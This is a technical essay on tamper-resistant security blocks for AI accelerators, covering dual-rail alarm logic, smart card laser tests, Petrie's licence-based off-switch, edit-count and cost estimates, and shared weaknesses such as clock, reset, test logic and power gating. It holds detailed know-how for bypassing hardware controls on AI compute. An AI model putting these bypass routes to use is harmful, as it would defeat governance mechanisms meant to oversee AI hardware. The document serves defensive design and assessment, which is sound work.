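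The same reasoning applies to stored values. Petrie suggests giving each block several redundant counters, so that one edit isn't enough to defeat it. But if the counters hold identical copies, a patch that ties all of them to the supply leaves them matching, and a comparison won't detect the change. Storing one copy with every bit inverted fixes this and adds little overhead, because a short that forces every bit to the same value can't leave the two copies as inverses of each other.

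Joining two wires doesn't always produce a clean 11 or 00. When one gate drives its wire high and another drives its wire low, the joined pair settles at an intermediate voltage that depends on the relative strength of the transistors. If that voltage is close to the gates' switching level, one gate may read it as high and another as low, and the pair looks valid. A designer can reduce the risk by making the transistors that pull a wire low much stronger than those that pull it high, so that a joined pair always settles near ground.

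### The Cambridge alarm code

Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a processor around two-wire signals in the early 2000s, in a European project to make smart cards harder to attack. Their circuits are self-timed, meaning they have no clock and each stage starts when its data arrives. A stage must therefore detect each new bit, even when it has the same value as the last one. Dual-rail logic makes this possible because the pair of wires returns to 00 after each bit.

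| First wire | Second wire | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no data |
| 0 | 1 | logical 0 |
| 1 | 0 | logical 1 |
| 1 | 1 | alarm |

Ordinary dual-rail circuits leave 11 unused. *Improving Smart Card Security using Self-timed Circuits*, by Moore, Anderson and colleagues, uses it as an alarm and analyses what a single fault could do. If the fault suppresses a bit, the circuit waits forever for the missing data. If it creates an extra bit, that bit typically jams the control circuit. If it turns a valid bit into 11, the alarm spreads from gate to gate and the chip deletes its data. A jammed chip stays jammed until someone resets it. The G3Card Consortium's *Public Final Report* (2003) describes the aim as a design in which the failure of any one transistor leads to a reset or a safe deadlock.

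The alarm doesn't spread by itself, because an ordinary gate can absorb it. A simple dual-rail OR gate that receives an alarm on one input and a logical 1 on the other will output a normal 1, and the next stage has no sign that anything is wrong. The designers therefore added circuitry that detects 11 on either input and forces both output wires high. For an adder with input pairs $a$, $b$ and $c$, the test is

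$$\text{alarm} = a_0a_1 + b_0b_1 + c_0c_1 ,$$

where a product means "and" and a plus sign means "or". The adder holds the result in a one-bit memory and feeds it to all four of its output wires, so that both outputs read 11 until the next reset.

Sensors for light, voltage or a broken mesh can send their alarms the same way. A gate merges the sensor's output into a pair of data wires, and the alarm then travels as corrupted data. This removes the need for a long "stop" wire that an attacker could cut, but the attacker could still target the short connection between the sensor and the data wires.

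### What attacks on the test chip found

The Cambridge group put the design on a chip called Springbank, made in a 180-nanometre process with features far larger than those of a current accelerator. The chip held five versions of the same small 16-bit processor, including a conventional clocked one and a secure dual-rail one. *Security Evaluation of Asynchronous Circuits*, by Fournier, Moore and colleagues, reports how well the chip resisted attack. Fournier worked for Gemplus, a smart card maker whose staff helped with the tests.

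The team fired a laser at the secure processor while it ran a short program. In many cases the processor spread an error signal and deadlocked, as intended. The paper gives no percentage, but it describes two places where the laser produced wrong data without an alarm.

One was the arithmetic unit, where hitting one region gave an incorrect result and hitting another made the unit return 1 every time. Some gates there lacked the extra alarm circuitry. The designers already knew this, and *Balanced Self-Checking Asynchronous Logic for Smart Card Applications*, another paper by Moore, Anderson and colleagues, attributes the omission to lack of time.

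The other was the registers, which hold the processor's working values. Each bit arrived on two wires, but the register stored it in a single flip-flop, a memory cell with two states. Both states were valid, so the cell couldn't record an error. The laser pulled both sides of the flip-flop low, and when the light went off, small differences between its transistors made it settle reliably at 1. The laser spot covered around 100 transistors, so the attacker didn't need to aim at a particular one.

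The register result matters most for a security block, because a usage allowance is a stored number. If an engineer protects the wires leading to the counter but builds it from ordinary flip-flops, a coarse disturbance can still write a valid value into it. Fournier and colleagues proposed a register with two flip-flops per bit, which can hold all four codes. It resets to the error state, and the processor must write a valid value before reading it. Disturbing either flip-flop alone, or forcing both to the same value, leaves an invalid code, so an attacker needs separate control of the two to forge a value.

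The processor tolerated short drops in its supply voltage, but drops lasting several tens of nanoseconds could make it load a value with every bit set to 1, whatever the memory held. A security block that loaded its allowance through a path with the same weakness would receive the largest possible number.

The consortium concluded that fully dual-rail circuits "were demonstrated to work very well" and that attackers could break the parts where designers had departed from the scheme. The designers were judging their own work, but they published its failures in detail, which makes the claim more believable. The evidence for shorts is still indirect. A short should be easier to catch than a momentary laser fault because it is still there at every later check. But nobody in these tests deposited metal on the chip or tried to keep the processor useful afterwards.

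### Using the idea in a clocked chip

Accelerators run on a clock, so part of the Cambridge protection doesn't carry over automatically. In a self-timed circuit, 00 stops everything because the next stage waits for data, but a clocked circuit reads whatever is on the wires at the next tick and continues. The designer of a clocked circuit has to add a check that rejects 00 as well as 11, and the block must treat a failed check as a refusal.

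A circuit described as "dual-rail" doesn't necessarily raise an alarm either. Sokolov, Murphy and colleagues, in *Improving the Security of Dual-Rail Circuits*, describe a clocked version intended to hide a chip's data from anyone measuring its power use. To even out power consumption, the wires alternate between 00 and 11 in the gaps between bits. Because 11 normally appears in every other gap, a simple detector for 11 would go off constantly. A check could still work if it ran only when a valid bit should be present. An assessor should ask to see what every gate and register along the path does on receiving 11 and on receiving 00.

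### How fast random signals reveal a short

Signals that change unpredictably offer another way to detect shorts, and they work for a shield mesh as well as for permission wires. Suppose two mesh lines carry independent random bits and an attacker joins them. Half the time both lines should carry the same value, and the short has no effect. The other half of the time they should differ, and the joined lines can't deliver both values correctly, so a comparator detects an error. If the attacker joins $k$ lines, the chance that $n$ checks all miss the short is

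$$P_{\text{missed}} = 2^{-n(k-1)} .$$

If a blob joins two lines, the chance that 20 checks all miss it is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. At a million checks per second, they take 20 microseconds. A larger blob is easier to catch. If it joins 43 lines, a single check misses it about once in four trillion tries.

If neighbouring lines always carry opposite values, the first check detects a short between them. But lines two places apart then carry the same value, so an attacker can join those without being noticed. Random bits take a few microseconds longer to reveal a short, but they work for any two lines. Neither arrangement detects a detour, because it links points that carry the same signal.

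### Edits that keep the signals valid

An attacker who can make precise edits can avoid the alarm by producing a valid code. In a clocked design, tying one permission wire to the supply and its partner to ground permanently holds the pair at 10. The Cambridge design resists this better because each stage waits for the wires to return to 00, so a pair stuck at 10 stops the circuit. A clocked design can get a similar benefit by requiring the permission to change unpredictably, as the random mesh does.

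But at some point a circuit has to convert the signals on the two wires, or the results of many checks, into a decision that controls the computing logic. If that decision travels on one wire, an attacker can bypass all the earlier coding by editing that wire. Moore and colleagues knew in 2002 that attackers had used lasers to destroy alarm circuits. Spreading the alarm through the data avoids a single target only up to the point where the data stops being dual-rail.

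Petrie proposes having the security block do some of the accelerator's essential work, such as routing data packets or adding numbers, with the security transistors right beside the ones that do this work. An attacker who forces the final decision then has to do so inside the block, close to circuits that must keep working. A designer could go further and make the essential circuit accept only dual-rail inputs, so that no single "run" wire exists. Researchers have also proved limits on how many tampered wires a coded circuit can withstand, but these help only if the number of edits is known.

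Dual-rail permission therefore raises the precision required for an edit but does not make it impossible. An attack that needed one patch a few micrometres wide now needs at least two accurate connections per block. This is a modest increase in work on one block for a laboratory that can already edit single wires at that depth, but someone with only an older FIB may be unable to do it.

### Area and speed

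Fournier and colleagues reported that the secure processor took up about twice the area of the clocked one, and thought better building blocks could reduce this to 1.5 times. *Balanced Self-Checking Asynchronous Logic* gives a ratio of nearly three for the same two processors. Neither paper explains the difference, so the higher figure is safer to plan for. The secure processor ran at 100 megahertz and the clocked one at 120.

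Tripling the area of a whole accelerator is not feasible, but the security blocks are small. By Petrie's estimate, 10,000 of them would take 0.5 per cent of the die, so building them entirely in dual-rail logic would take about 1.5 per cent. Much of each block checks digital signatures, so using dual-rail logic only for the final result of that check, the allowance counter and the permission path would take less area. However, every conversion from one wire to two would then need its own protection, and the Springbank chip showed that mistakes happen at these boundaries.

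### False alarms over years of use

A check that runs a million times a second has many chances to go wrong. Over three years, 10,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would carry out about $10^{22}$ checks. If a stray error affected one check in a billion, which is an assumed and rather pessimistic rate, every accelerator would raise ten false alarms a second.

Locking the chip only after several errors in a row solves most of this problem. If the errors are independent, three in a row occur once in $10^{27}$ checks, so the expected number of false alarms over the whole fleet's lifetime is far less than one. A real short between two random lines produces an error half the time, so three in a row take 14 checks on average, which delays the lock by only about 14 microseconds.

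However, disturbances aren't always independent. When thousands of computing circuits start at once, the supply voltage could drop and cause a run of errors in many blocks together. The G3Card Consortium mentions a similar problem in ordinary smart cards, where inserting the card into a reader was sometimes enough to set off the slow-clock sensors. Self-timed circuits cope better because they slow down when the voltage falls, so their sensors need to react only to large faults. A clocked accelerator lacks that tolerance, so its designer would have to space the checks further apart than the longest normal disturbance, or repeat them after the voltage recovers.

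### What the chip should do after detecting a short

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the alarm triggers. If it resets the allowance, the owner loses some work and has to request a new licence, but if it locks the accelerator permanently, the owner has to replace it. If any of 10,000 blocks on a chip could trigger the permanent lock, each would have to average less than one false alarm in ten million years to keep losses below one accelerator in a thousand per year.

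| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the allowance to zero (Petrie) | a new licence | proposal |
| Deadlock until restart (Moore and colleagues) | lost work | built, 180 nm smart card chip |
| Destroy a key (Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues) | whatever depends on the key | built, 3 nm circuit |
| Trip antifuses throughout the chip (Petrie and Aarne) | the accelerator | proposal |
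| Destroy the chip physically (BSides Las Vegas) | the accelerator, and a safety hazard | trials on GPUs, mixed results |

A reset is usually enough against a permanent short, because the short is still there when the chip restarts, so the check fails again and the block stays locked. The check must finish before the computing circuits start, since an attacker can make the edit with the power off. A permanent lock is more useful against an attacker who keeps trying, because it prevents them from learning from a failed attempt and correcting it on the same chip. It also stops attacks that disturb the chip only briefly, which leave nothing for a later check to find.

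Of these circuits, the self-destructing key is made with the most advanced process. It comes from the University of Vermont and was presented at a leading chip-design conference in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024). A physical unclonable function derives a key from tiny random differences between transistors, so the chip doesn't have to store the key in ordinary memory. To destroy the key, the circuit permanently damages the cells that produce it, using high currents that displace metal and voltages that break down the insulation in transistors.

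Hunt-Schroeder, who works for Marvell, explains in the company's blog post *Self Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip* that only the keys self-destruct and the rest of the chip keeps working. That suits a chip that guards secrets, but an accelerator that lost its key would stop only if it needed the key to compute. Petrie and Aarne consider making accelerators need a key, for instance by encrypting the firmware or the tuning values that the chip needs to run properly. They also note that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every accelerator, and that one rogue employee could leak it. Tuning values that differ from chip to chip would be harder to share.

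The team reports 3.48 errors per 100,000 bits for the circuit, and these errors could also cause false alarms. If the errors are independent, a 256-bit key would have at least one wrong bit in about one reading out of 110. The chip would need error correction, and a designer shouldn't treat a single failed reading as evidence of an attack.

Other responses disable the accelerator itself. O'Gara and colleagues list blowing fuses that hold calibration values, or moving important functions into reprogrammable logic and erasing its configuration. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and designing it to fail if they connect. This would be very hard to reverse, but the designer would have to build it in from the start, and it depends on a high voltage that an attacker might cut off. Petrie and Aarne also suggest charging large capacitors during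 normal use and discharging them into the chip when it detects tampering. This needs no change to the accelerator die, but a coarse short can drain capacitors on a circuit board before they damage the chip.

Physically destroying the chip has not proved reliable. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at BSides Las Vegas, reports eight trials with small explosives on a type of data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk leaves connecting the explosives to a tamper detector for future work, and an owner would also need permits and safe ways to handle the equipment.

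### Lockouts on large processors

None of these works documents a large processor that locks its whole die when it detects a short. The evidence comes from a two-decade-old smart card processor and a key circuit that is a small part of a modern chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is still a challenge to fit tamper detection and response to current AI accelerators at a reasonable cost. Petrie and Aarne explicitly aim to keep false alarms rare, but the tamper responses they describe are still proposals.

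Accelerator makers may not want such a lockout. NVIDIA has argued publicly against kill switches in GPUs, saying they create single points of failure that hostile actors could exploit. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its objection is partly valid for permanent locks, because anyone who learned to trigger one remotely could destroy a customer's accelerators. Petrie's independent blocks reduce that danger because they reset instead of destroying anything, and his security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work.

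## Counting the edits when security circuits are spread across the chip

Two accurate connections inside one security block unlock only the small part of the accelerator that the block controls. The off-switch Petrie proposes relies on this. In most security problems, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past all of them without breaking the chip. No chip has been built to his design, so nobody has yet counted the edits on a real layout. Bypassing the same 10,000 blocks could take one edit, 10,000 edits or several times that.

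### What each block does

Petrie calls each block a "deadman's switch" because it locks unless new licences keep arriving. He prefers this to a remote "off" command, which can't reliably reach a chip that its owner keeps offline or shielded. To get authorisation, the block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number used only once. The owner forwards the nonce to the authoriser, who signs a licence for that nonce alone. A recorded licence can't be reused because the block will have a new nonce by then.

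The block checks signatures with a public key that the manufacturer builds into the wiring. This key can verify a licence but can't produce one, so an attacker who takes a chip apart finds no secret that would unlock the others. The attacker's remaining options are to edit every chip, find a flaw in the design or steal the private key from the authoriser.

Most of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for each block go into the circuit that checks signatures, for which he cites a published design with fewer than 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. His estimate that 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the die leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip. He is also inconsistent about the number of blocks. He expects a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which fits about 1,000 blocks, whereas 10,000 would produce 160 kilobytes.

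Petrie also suggests adding some blocks that use AES with a secret key, in case quantum computers break public-key signatures. He gives the area of a protected AES core as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process, which is almost certainly wrong. He cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), but its abstract gives only relative savings, such as 55 per cent less area than the best comparable design. Circuit area is usually measured in gate equivalents, each the area of one simple two-input gate. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues used 2,400 gate equivalents for an unprotected AES circuit, the smallest reported at the time, and *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) gives 6,000 for a protected one. Even 2,400 gates in 20 square micrometres would have only 0.008 square micrometres each, while a simple gate in a typical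 40 nm library takes about 0.7. A protected core would need more than 4,000 square micrometres, about 200 times Petrie's figure.

Petrie's conclusion that the blocks are small still holds despite the error. At four transistors per gate, the protected core has 24,000 transistors, fewer than the main block. At that size, 30,000 cores would take up 0.9 per cent of Nvidia's H100, the accelerator Petrie uses for comparison. The longer keys Petrie wants would increase this somewhat. An assessor can accept the conclusion but shouldn't repeat the figure of 20 square micrometres.

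### Every block or a majority

Petrie says in his introduction that an attacker must circumvent "every single security block", but in describing the design he says only a majority. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, the difference is almost 5,000 edits. He justifies the majority by saying that a fault in any local part makes the whole computation faulty. Taken literally, this supports "every", since a single locked adder would spoil the result. A smaller number is enough only if the chip can work around its locked parts, and in that case there is no particular reason for the threshold to be half.

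Large processors can often work around dead parts because they consist of many identical cores, and makers sell dies with some defective cores turned off. The H100 die, for example, has 144 computing units, of which the main server version uses 132. An attacker can therefore ignore a security block inside a core they don't need, but has to deal with one in a circuit that every job uses, such as the connection to memory.

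Suppose that the chip has $c$ cores with $b$ blocks in each, and another $s$ blocks in shared circuits. If the attacker wants a fraction $f$ of the cores and each block takes $e$ edits, the total is

$$n = e\,(s + f\,c\,b).$$

Suppose a chip has 100 cores with 90 blocks each and another 1,000 blocks in shared circuits, for 10,000 in all. At one edit per block, an attacker needs 10,000 edits to use the whole chip, 5,500 to use half the cores and 1,900 to use a tenth of them. The attacker must edit every shared block, but within the cores, only the blocks in those they want to use. The designer should be able to give all these numbers for the real layout.

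*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) points out that an attacker can defeat a signature check by forcing the one wire that carries the answer "correct". In that case $e$ is 1, however large the signature circuit is. Redundant counters or dual-rail permission raise $e$ to 2 or more only if their results don't meet on a single wire before they reach the computing logic.

### How many chips survive

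If every edit succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a chip needs $n$ of them, the fraction of chips that still work is

$$Y = p^n .$$

If a chip needs 1,000 edits and each edit has a 99 per cent chance of success, only 0.004 per cent of the chips will work, about one in 23,000. A success rate of 99.9 per cent per edit raises that to 37 per cent. With 10,000 edits, the attacker needs a rate of 99.99 per cent to get the same 37 per cent. For half the chips to work after 10,000 edits, no more than about one edit in 14,000 can fail.

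These numbers look decisive, but they treat every failed edit as the end of the chip. A cut that stops too early does no harm, and the operator can go back and finish it. Let $s_1$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that it does fatal damage, with harmless failures making up the rest. If the attacker can repeat harmless failures, each edit eventually succeeds with probability

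$$p = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + d}.$$

Suppose 90 per cent of attempts succeed, 0.1 per cent ruin the chip and 9.9 per cent do nothing. Without retries, no chip would survive 1,000 edits. With retries, 33 per cent of chips survive, and the work takes only 11 per cent more attempts. The rate of fatal damage therefore matters much more than the success rate, and laboratories publish even less about it.

To retry an edit, the attacker has to know that it failed. Petrie's blocks make a failure fairly easy to notice, because the circuit that a locked block controls stops. A block that returned wrong results instead would be harder to trace, but also harder for the manufacturer to debug.

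The formula also assumes that failures are spread evenly over all the chips. Suppose instead that the laboratory aligns one chip in a hundred badly and every edit on it fails, while every edit on the other 99 succeeds. The average success rate is still 99 per cent, but 99 per cent of the chips work instead of 0.004 per cent. Real failures probably lie between these extremes, since uneven thinning or a poor reference image affects many edits on the same chip. An assessor therefore can't work out how many working chips an attacker would get from the average success rate alone, even if it is well measured.

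### What spare cores do for an attacker

Spare cores reduce the number of edits only in proportion, so an attacker who gives up half the cores makes about half as many edits. They improve the chance of survival much more. If a bad edit destroys one core and leaves the rest running, the exponent in that core's chance of survival is the number of blocks inside it, not the number on the whole chip. The table uses the example chip, with 1,000 shared blocks, 90 blocks in each core and one edit per block.

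| Success of each edit | Chips on which all 1,000 shared edits work | Cores that work on such a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99% |

At a 99 per cent success rate per block, only the shared blocks protect the chip. If the designer had put all 10,000 blocks inside the cores, 100 in each, the attacker would nearly always get a working chip, with an average of 37 of its 100 cores usable. An owner of 10,000 accelerators would still have the computing power of 3,700.

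A designer should therefore put many of the blocks in circuits that every job needs, or make each core depend on blocks in its neighbours. But shared circuits are often the busiest parts of a chip, where a small delay slows everything, and if cores depend on each other, the manufacturer can no longer sell a die with a few defects. Petrie wants to put blocks where the timing has some slack, which is sensible engineering but may keep them out of the places where they protect most.

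Spare cores don't help the attacker with time. Getting 37 cores out of 100 in this way means attempting all 10,000 edits.

### Machine time and a dispute about price

At one hour per edit, making 10,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips takes 100 million machine-hours, or about 11,400 machine-years. Finishing within the three years or so that an accelerator stays useful would take 3,800 machines running day and night, which is probably more suitable machines than exist. If one edit per chip is enough, the job takes 1.1 machine-years.

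This ratio of 10,000 to one explains a 2025 dispute on the forum LessWrong. In *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*, Cale asked what it costs to change a chip's logic and whether someone could do it to a whole data centre. Vladimir Nesov expected it to be "completely infeasible" for more than 10,000 chips. Jonathan H answered that it would probably cost less than $1,000.

Nesov assumed that an attacker would need to make many edits. He pictured copies of the checking circuit all over the chip, with fine wiring several layers down that an attacker would have to modify without damaging the layers above. He added that an attacker can practise on a few chips first, so making a chip destroy itself when it detects an attack doesn't help much. He thought the important question was whether the method works in bulk and leaves chips that run for weeks without attention. He said he was reasoning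 from general principle, without specific knowledge of how such edits work.

Jonathan H estimated the price of a single modification from a FIB rental of $100 to $350 an hour, depending on the university, less than an hour for the edit, and about a day of preparation for one chip. After the hour of beam time, his total leaves at least $650 for the day of preparation, which is plausible for an easy job. However, he took the preparation time from IOActive (2025), which describes using a FIB to read data from antifuse memory on a 40 nm microcontroller. When Cale objected that reading isn't editing, Jonathan H agreed but stood by the estimate because the same machine does both. But finding the right wire in an accelerator and cutting it without damaging anything else is a much bigger job than reading a regular block of memory.

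Some of his technical points also overestimate what an attacker can do. He put gallium edits at about 7 nanometres and helium edits at 1 to 2, but those are beam sizes, not hole sizes. His preference for attacking from the back of the die is well founded. He works for TamperSec, which develops enclosures to protect AI hardware from this kind of modification, so the company gains if buyers think chips are easy to edit.

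The two men's claims are consistent once the number of edits is specified. The table applies Jonathan H's hourly prices to 10,000 chips at one hour per edit. It leaves out the costs of preparation and ruined chips.

| Edits per chip | Cost per chip | Cost for 10,000 chips | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 to $350 | $1 million to $3.5 million | 1.1 |
| 100 | $10,000 to $35,000 | $100 million to $350 million | 114 |
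| 1,000 | $100,000 to $350,000 | $1 billion to $3.5 billion | 1,140 |
| 10,000 | $1 million to $3.5 million | $10 billion to $35 billion | 11,400 |

If an accelerator costs $30,000, editing it becomes more expensive than buying another somewhere between 86 and 300 edits. But a buyer who can't get accelerators legally may pay far more than the list price. Petrie designs mainly against a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. That budget would pay for roughly 290 to 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips, so the project could afford to unlock them if each needed 100 edits, but not if each really needed 10,000.

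The weakest assumption in this estimate is one hour per edit, which suits a laboratory doing one job for one customer. Someone repeating the same edits on thousands of identical chips would automate the work. At one minute per edit, the total would fall from 11,400 machine-years to 190, or about 64 machines running for three years. No published work shows that pace on an advanced chip, but a state could afford that many machines, so requiring many edits protects a chip only as long as each edit stays slow.

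*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers and judges that physical attacks by those above the lowest tier are realistic "but still selective rather than industrial". That holds for work inside the die, but an industry can form quickly around simpler changes. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. If a design flaw reduced the attack to soldering one wire per board, a similar workshop could process 10,000 accelerators.

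### What the blocks have in common

Ten thousand blocks can't all be fully separate, because they sit on one die and the manufacturer has to power, clock and test them. Many of them depend on the same wire, supply or circuit, called a common point. If interfering with a common point unlocks every block, an attacker doesn't have to edit each one separately.

| Common point | How it could unlock many blocks | What the designer should show |
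|---|---|---|
| Clock | the counters stop while the computing circuits run on, so the allowance never falls | the counter and the logic it controls share the same local clock |
| Reset | a shared wire loads a starting allowance above zero | every reset leads to zero |
| Power | the blocks lose power and their outputs rest at "run" | an unpowered block reads as a refusal |
| Test logic | a tester writes any value into the counters | test mode clears the allowance and blocks computing |
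| Data paths | a job uses only circuits that no block controls | an audit of the final layout |
| Repeated layout | one weak spot recurs in every block | several different layouts |
| Programming voltage | blocks that count used licences in antifuses stop counting | each block confirms every write |

Blocks usually share some of their wiring, but not all of it. A clock reaches the blocks through a tree of branches, and if each branch serves 100 blocks, stopping 100 branches has the same effect as 10,000 separate edits. At Jonathan H's prices, this cuts the cost per chip from millions of dollars to tens of thousands. Branches higher up the tree also tend to use wider wires, which are easier to edit.

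Test logic is probably the most awkward entry in the table. After manufacture, engineers check billions of transistors through a limited number of contacts, so they link the chip's storage cells into long chains and shift test values through them. If the allowance counters are in those chains, anyone who can switch on test mode can fill the counters. Leaving the security blocks out of the chains closes this route but makes defective blocks harder to find. Manufacturers normally disable test mode before sale, but the circuit that keeps it disabled is itself a common point.

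The risk of cutting power is easy to overlook. To save energy, designers often switch off parts of a chip and add small gates that hold the outputs of those parts at a fixed value. If that value were "run" for the security blocks, putting them to sleep would unlock everything. In a related case, CASA's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* reports that a team from Ruhr University Bochum and Worcester Polytechnic Institute put FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after purchase, into a controlled sleep state without triggering their built-in security mechanisms. An attacker may also briefly disturb the power supply to make many running blocks fail at once.

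An attacker needs no edits to use a data path that no block controls. In what Petrie calls an execution bypass, the attacker rewrites the software to use only such paths. If the blocks guard the matrix-multiplication units but not the general-purpose arithmetic units beside them, the attacker would lose much of the chip's speed but could start at once on all 10,000 accelerators. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that several blocks control every path. A path should open only when all of its blocks permit it, because if any one block could open it alone, adding blocks would make the attack easier.

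A flaw in a repeated layout makes each edit quicker and safer, because the laboratory solves the problem once and repeats the solution 10,000 times. It doesn't by itself reduce the number of edits, since the attacker still has to alter every block. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same logical design. That protects against a badly placed wire but not against a mistake in the logic, which every layout would share. If the signature check accepted some malformed licence, that licence would open every block on every chip. Petrie also suggests mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography, which addresses this problem provided that the chip can't do useful work until blocks of every kind have accepted a licence.

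Designers can look for many of these faults with the simulations they routinely run to prepare manufacturing tests, which model wires stuck at 0 or 1. Running them on every wire that reaches more than one security block would show whether any of these wires, when stuck, unlocks more than its share of the chip. The simulations wouldn't cover clocks that stop halfway or voltages between 0 and 1.

### A theorem about tampered wires

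All these estimates depend on what a laboratory can do, so a proof would be more reassuring. Ishai and colleagues have a proof that sounds close to what a designer needs. It shows that their circuits keep their secret even when an attacker can tamper with any wire, including the wires of the tamper detector.

The attacker in their model interacts with a running circuit and, in each clock cycle, can force up to $t$ new wires to 1, to 0 or to the opposite of their proper values. This limit covers only new faults in each cycle. Forced wires can stay forced, so the attacker may eventually control every wire in the circuit. The theorem is that a designer can convert any circuit into one that does the same job and reveals practically nothing to such an attacker beyond what ordinary use would reveal.

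The construction extends the two-wire code by carrying each bit on $2kt$ wires, where $k$ sets the level of security. All 0s represent 0, all 1s represent 1, and any mixture is an error. A gate that receives an error outputs a fixed pattern, half 0s and half 1s, and a final stage spreads it until the circuit has erased its memory. To disguise that pattern as a valid bit, the attacker must force at least $kt$ wires, which takes at least $k$ cycles. The circuit keeps changing its internal values at random, so a partly forced set of wires almost always turns into an error before the attacker has finished. The attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as $k$ grows.

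If the attacker can only force wires to 0, two wires per bit are enough, even with no limit on the number of faults per cycle, because forcing wires to 0 can never turn one valid pair into the other. Within the model, a short to ground can't reveal the secret, however many wires it covers.

An accelerator's owner with an ion beam doesn't fit this model well. The attacker in the theorem can't add or replace wires, but joining wires is a basic FIB operation. Ishai and colleagues explain that no general protection is possible against someone who can add wires, because that person could run one from every memory cell to the output. The theorem also limits the number of changes per cycle, but an owner who switches the chip off can make thousands between one cycle and the next. To counter a slowed clock, Ishai and colleagues propose memory that fades unless the circuit refreshes it, so that a long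 pause destroys the secret. An accelerator built this way would need to receive its secret again after every power cut.

More fundamentally, the theorem protects secrets. It allows the attacker to break the circuit's function, on the grounds that a broken circuit reveals no secrets. Petrie's main block contains no secret, and its attacker wants the neighbouring circuits to compute without permission. The theorem would become relevant if the accelerator needed a secret to compute, so that erasing the secret stopped the computation.

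The circuits would also have to be much larger. With $k = 40$ and only one new fault allowed per cycle, each bit needs 80 wires. If the blocks grew in proportion, their share of the die would rise from 0.5 per cent to 40 per cent, and the gates would need far more inputs.

One of the paper's results does support spreading circuits out. The constructions withstand any number of simultaneous faults as long as no more than $t$ fall in the same area, so the attack doesn't get easier as the circuit grows. The same is true of well-separated security blocks, if they share nothing that an attacker can use.

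### Whether the switch is itself a weakness

The attackers discussed so far want to unlock the chip. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA objects to kill switches because attackers could use them to turn chips off. The company rejects any hardware control that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could access encrypted messages using stored copies of the keys, and researchers then found flaws that allowed tampering with the system. NVIDIA's alternative is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can compromise the whole system.

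Petrie agrees about single points of failure and tries to avoid them by scattering the blocks. The design isn't secret either, because the owner handles every nonce and licence, and it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. But a hacker could cut off the supply of licences, and all the accelerators would stop when their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency channels for delivering them, including satellite links and physical transport of storage devices.

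The private key that signs licences remains a single point of failure, however many blocks there are. A thief who copies it can license every chip that trusts it, and someone who destroys every copy locks those chips permanently. Petrie's safeguards are special hardware for storing the keys, backups in several places, signatures that need several independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. These partly conflict, since every backup protects against loss but gives a thief another target. Requiring several parties to sign is the best safeguard, because a single theft is then not enough to issue a licence.

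NVIDIA's objection is stronger where it calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Petrie builds the public key into the wiring so that nobody can change it, by accident or on purpose. This also means nobody can replace it if the matching private key is stolen, and the stolen key stays valid for as long as the chips run. Giving each batch its own key would limit the damage, but each new key would require at least one new photomask, the stencil for a layer of the chip. Masks are expensive for the most advanced processes, so batches would probably be large.

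Like attackers, owners face a reliability problem. If a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to work and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's working life, about 1 per cent of accelerators will lock up without any attack. Petrie expects the techniques chip makers use for other repeated circuits to keep such failures rare. Allowing the chip to run without the affected core would keep most of these accelerators usable, but it would also let an attacker continue after a botched edit.

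## Checking for attacks that need no chip editing, and adding an enclosure

At one hour per edit, changing 10,000 security blocks on each of 10,000 chips would cost billions of dollars. An attacker who can make the same chips accept a false licence without altering their wiring avoids that cost. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) describes attacks that broke the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with a circuit board costing about $30. An assessor should look for attacks like these before spending much time counting the edits needed.

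| Route | What the attacker gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | the chip accepts something it should refuse | repeated checks, sensors, limits on what one error can achieve |
| Reading a stored key | the power to impersonate the chip, or to forge permissions | keeping no useful secret on the chip |
| Intercepting signals between chips | secrets in transit, or a chance to alter messages | encryption and authentication |
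| Replacing a separate security chip | a substitute that always grants permission | authentication, or a check inside the accelerator |

### Disturbing a running chip

A digital circuit works correctly only while its voltage, clock and temperature stay within limits. Briefly pushing one of these outside its limits can make a processor skip an instruction or change a stored bit. If the skipped instruction was the one that rejects a bad signature, the chip continues as if the signature were good. This attack, called fault injection, leaves the wiring unchanged, so an attacker may have to repeat it every time the chip starts.

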